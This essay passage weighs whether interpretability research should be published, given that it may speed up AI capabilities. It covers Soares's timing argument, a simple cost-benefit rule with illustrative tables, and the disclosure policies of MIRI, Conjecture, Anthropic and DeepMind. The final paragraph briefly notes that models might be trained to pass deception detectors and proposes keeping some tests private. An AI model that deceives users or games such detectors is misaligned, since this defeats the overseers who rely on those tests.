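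In an earlier essay, *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares challenges the comparison on which Hobbhahn and Chan rely. He rejects the argument that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. Suppose that aligning very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 180 people could do 900 of those person-years in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If very capable AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A finding that brings it two years closer leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if the same finding saves hundreds of person-years on the other pieces.

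Soares invented these numbers for illustration, and no part of alignment may take that long. The argument also depends on the deadline being close to the time the longest part takes. If very capable AI is only five years away, a 25-year project won't finish in time whether or not anyone publishes. Still, the example shows why saving labour doesn't necessarily make up for losing time.

James Payor, who commented on Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, was more worried about who would use the findings. Capability research has more people, more attention and stronger incentives, and Payor thought improving models was easier than understanding them. Payor admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits but expected publishing it had been "pretty harmful", because it had inspired architectures such as Hyena as well as more interpretability research. Hyena has had limited adoption, so it is weak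 evidence for such a strong judgement, and Payor conceded that not much had happened yet in either direction.

A reader of Soares's 2023 essay gave a reason to expect interpretability research to influence capabilities more in the future. Apart from larger scale, most advances seemed to have come from trying many changes and keeping what worked. As models grow, each trial costs more, so researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas. This argument is strongest for methods that help only in large runs, since developers can still test many other ideas on small models.

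Another reader pointed out that only people who already worry about AI would respond to a request for voluntary restraint. The fastest progress would then come from teams that share freely and assume alignment will need no special effort. This objection is more serious for a request to stop capability research than for a request to keep a few interpretability results private.

### The case for openness

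Safety research is a much smaller field than capability research, so saving both fields the same amount of work speeds up safety more. Suppose, using invented headcounts, that 300 people work on safety and 10,000 work on capabilities. A finding that saves each field ten person-years of work would move safety forward by about 12 days and capabilities by about nine hours. To move both fields forward by the same amount of time, the finding would have to save capability researchers about 33 times as much work as it saves safety researchers.

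That could happen, because a larger field has more people who might find a use for the result, and a cheaper way to train models helps with every later model. But a finding that helps only people who study how networks work is clearly worth publishing.

The forum user 1a3orn replied to Soares that people underestimate the harm of secrecy when they think of interpretability as a theory that one great insight will complete. Interpretability also produces software, and "technology becomes good because it is used". Cars and programming libraries improved through thousands of small changes, many prompted by users' complaints. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their models and did so.

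This is a good argument for releasing tools, but a weaker one for publishing every discovery made with them. It also applies less clearly to a tool that could explain an entire network in plain terms. When someone asked about publishing such a tool in the discussion with Hobbhahn and Chan, a defender of openness found the case unclear, because the main benefit of publishing is to speed up interpretability research, and the tool would leave little of that research to do.

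Secrecy makes recruitment harder as well. An academic at the University of Melbourne argued that colleagues who regularly publish machine learning papers will keep publishing regardless, and that it would be better if they published on alignment. The academic conceded that these colleagues would be drawn to topics that also help capabilities. Payor called seeking prestige from capability researchers "drinking from a poisoned well", because those researchers will give the most credit to whatever helps them most. Payor would rather recruit by inviting people to workshops, which avoids that problem but is unlikely to reach talented people whom nobody in the field has met.

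Neel Nanda thought interpretability had so far done little for either alignment or capabilities. Nanda agreed with Soares that real success would help both, but expected the benefits to outweigh the harms and opposed secrecy. Nanda was especially concerned about beginners who worry that their work is dangerous. A first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental capability advance.

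Nanda thought that, for experienced researchers, choosing what to study matters more than deciding whether to publish. Someone whose result would be harmful if made public should probably have studied something else. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, gave similar advice and added that people who take on risky work should not stand to profit from it. Casper also noted that many techniques for making networks more interpretable make them worse at their tasks, which is a good reason to publish those techniques.

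### A simple decision rule

Much of this dispute is about sizes, and a simple rule makes them explicit. Let S be the months of safety progress that come from publishing a result instead of showing it only to trusted colleagues. Let C be the expected number of months by which publishing brings capabilities forward. If v is the value of one month of safety progress and h is the harm from a one-month speed-up, publishing is the better choice when

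S × v > C × h, or equivalently S/C > h/v.

Setting h equal to v is a reasonable start, because losing a month before very capable systems arrive means losing about a month of safety research. The true harm is greater if the research has long steps that nobody can shorten, as in Soares's example, or if the last months before then are the most productive. It is smaller if safety researchers need stronger models to make progress. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this as a reason for building such models, since some serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.

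The table applies the rule to two imaginary results. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Another circuit in a small model | A major insight into how transformers work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress from publishing (S) | 0.2 months | 1 month |
| Chance that leading developers use it | 1% | 30% |
| Speed-up if they use it | 1 month | 6 months |
| Expected speed-up (C) | 0.01 months | 1.8 months |
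| Publish if h/v is below | 20 | 0.56 |

The researcher should publish the circuit unless a month's speed-up does more than 20 times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. If the harm and the good are equal (h = v), the researcher should keep the major insight private. But if another group would have found the insight two months later anyway, publishing speeds up capabilities by at most two months instead of six. Publishing then becomes the better choice, because the expected speed-up is only 0.6 months. Lowering the chance of use from 30% to 10% has the same effect.

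The decision about publishing a major insight therefore depends mostly on whether developers would use it and how soon someone else would find it. Both are hard to know in advance, and even years later, how soon someone else would have found induction heads is still a rough guess. These uncertainties hardly matter for ordinary results.

The same numbers show what a blanket rule would cost. Suppose that a field produces 99 ordinary circuits and one major insight, and that the effects simply add up. With h equal to v, the policies compare as follows, in months of safety progress:

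| Policy | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 20.8 | 2.8 | 18.0 |
| Withhold only the major insight | 19.8 | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping every result secret is by far the worst policy. Reviewing each result adds only 0.8 months, which is less than the researchers' time the review might take. But if h is five times v, publishing everything has a net value of only 6.9 months, compared with 14.9 months for withholding the insight. Review then matters a great deal, provided that the reviewers recognise which result to withhold.

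People who use such a rule can easily deceive themselves. A commenter on Soares's 2022 essay warned that estimates of this kind can support any conclusion, and that researchers will want to conclude that their own work is good. This is a reason to have someone outside the project choose the inputs, and to distrust a decision that would change if one input were doubled or halved.

### What organisations have done

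The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted an unusually strict policy. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

Soares explained the risk with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy by giving an upper and a lower limit for each result, but it never makes them faster, so a similar discovery about AI would be safe to share. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to inventing machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make, and thought this called for caution and possibly very long delays.

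MIRI also had a psychological reason for keeping its research private. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. MIRI expected privacy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback and more difficulty attracting staff and donors.

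In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that MIRI's secrecy would at least generate data about the consequences of such a policy. At the end of 2020, Soares judged that the private research had largely failed. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. In December 2024, a MIRI staff member said that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". MIRI had chosen very difficult problems, so secrecy may not have caused the failure. But outsiders could not find mistakes in work they had never seen, and they still can't judge whether it contained anything dangerous.

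The AI company Conjecture wrote much more detailed rules. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the development of very capable AI. It has three levels:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know.
- **Private:** members of named groups may know.
- **Public:** anyone may know. Posts on forums such as LessWrong count as public.

At Conjecture, a new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts out secret. Private information can be made public only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted people outside it agree. Anyone who intentionally leaks a secret, including a senior manager, loses their job. Conjecture considers it hazardous even to reveal that it uses a published technique to train networks faster, because that would draw other developers' attention to the technique.

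Conjecture said it published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* partly to encourage accountability at organisations that train large models. Many people at other organisations expressed support, but Conjecture reported that none of those organisations had publicly committed to a similar policy. Outsiders can't measure what the policy achieved, because Conjecture tries to hide even the number of its secret projects. The company later moved away from mechanistic interpretability, so it applied the policy to this type of research only briefly.

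In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up capabilities progress. This category includes research that makes language models more efficient, so under this policy the scaling-law paper that some of Anthropic's founders wrote at OpenAI would probably stay internal. However, Anthropic has published a good deal of research on both mechanistic interpretability and influence functions, which it classes as alignment science.

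Chris Olah wrote in 2023 that Anthropic considers no research area automatically safe to publish, which would include interpretability. The company weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to describe in detail what the company considers safe. A reply to *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?* (2023) noted that this made Anthropic's policy much less public than Conjecture's.

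Anthropic also guards its methods when outsiders review its work, as its redactions to METR's assessment show. But a company that sells AI would do the same to protect its business. Safety and commercial motives for secrecy may increasingly coincide for interpretability too. Amodei (2025) wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations of a model's decisions. Anthropic would have a financial reason to keep private any finding that gave it such an advantage.

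Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules mainly for competitive reasons, according to an April 2025 *Financial Times* report based on interviews with current and former researchers. They described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that the company considered strategic. The change evidently did not stop DeepMind's interpretability team from publishing, since the team announced its move away from full reverse-engineering in December 2025. But rules that protect a company's competitive position can also hold back results that would embarrass it, including some that matter for safety.

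None of these organisations has published a record of what it withheld and what happened afterwards, so it is impossible to say how much any policy slowed capabilities.

### Between secrecy and full release

Researchers can reduce the speed-up from their work by delaying publication. If another group would make the same discovery in six months, waiting four months to publish cuts the speed-up from six months to two. A short delay can thus remove most of the speed-up when others are close to the same discovery, as they were with attention sinks. If rediscovery would take three years, a four-month delay achieves little. MIRI noted that waiting also gives other safety researchers less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to duplicate the work.

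Sharing the result privately in the meantime avoids some of that loss. Hobbhahn and Chan described audiences ranging from a few colleagues who receive a confidential draft, through safety forums and online preprints, to major conferences. They argued that most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a small community, which a researcher can reach without publicity. But a forum post can spread far beyond its usual readers. Nanda's research on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data, circulated widely among academics after a popular Twitter thread.

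A trusted network is hard to build. When asked how sharing would work outside a single organisation, Payor had no good answer for independent researchers, but suggested a website where people choose who can read their work, perhaps with legal agreements not to use it for capabilities. One researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted wanted to set up confidentiality agreements early, even if they relied only on honour, because arranging them later would take time when time was shortest.

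The network would also have to decide whether to admit people who work at AI companies. They do much of the best interpretability research, but they would have to keep useful findings from their own colleagues. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) takes the pessimistic view that people who join the field to make AI safe may end up building tools that companies use to improve their products. Excluding company researchers would avoid this conflict, but it would also shut out many of the people best placed to apply a safety finding to a leading model.

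Researchers can also publish a finding without its code, trained models or settings. This works best for methods that are difficult to reproduce, such as an efficient system for selecting training data. It offers much less protection for an explanation of how a model works, because others can use the idea itself with little delay. For example, Olsson and colleagues' description of induction heads helped the designers of H3, even though it didn't explain how to build a better architecture.

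The remaining option is to choose questions whose answers help safety much more than capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that methods for detecting a property, such as probes, were less risky than fundamental insights, which could change how developers design and train models. They also saw little risk in finding more evidence for a known result. Nanda suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without also improving anyone's understanding of models.

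Even a detector can be risky to publish, because developers might train models to pass it. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore wanted to hold back some tests. A researcher could publish evidence that a model deceives its users and describe the general method, but give the exact test only to independent evaluators. This would protect the test and still disclose the problem, but other researchers would find it harder to check the result.
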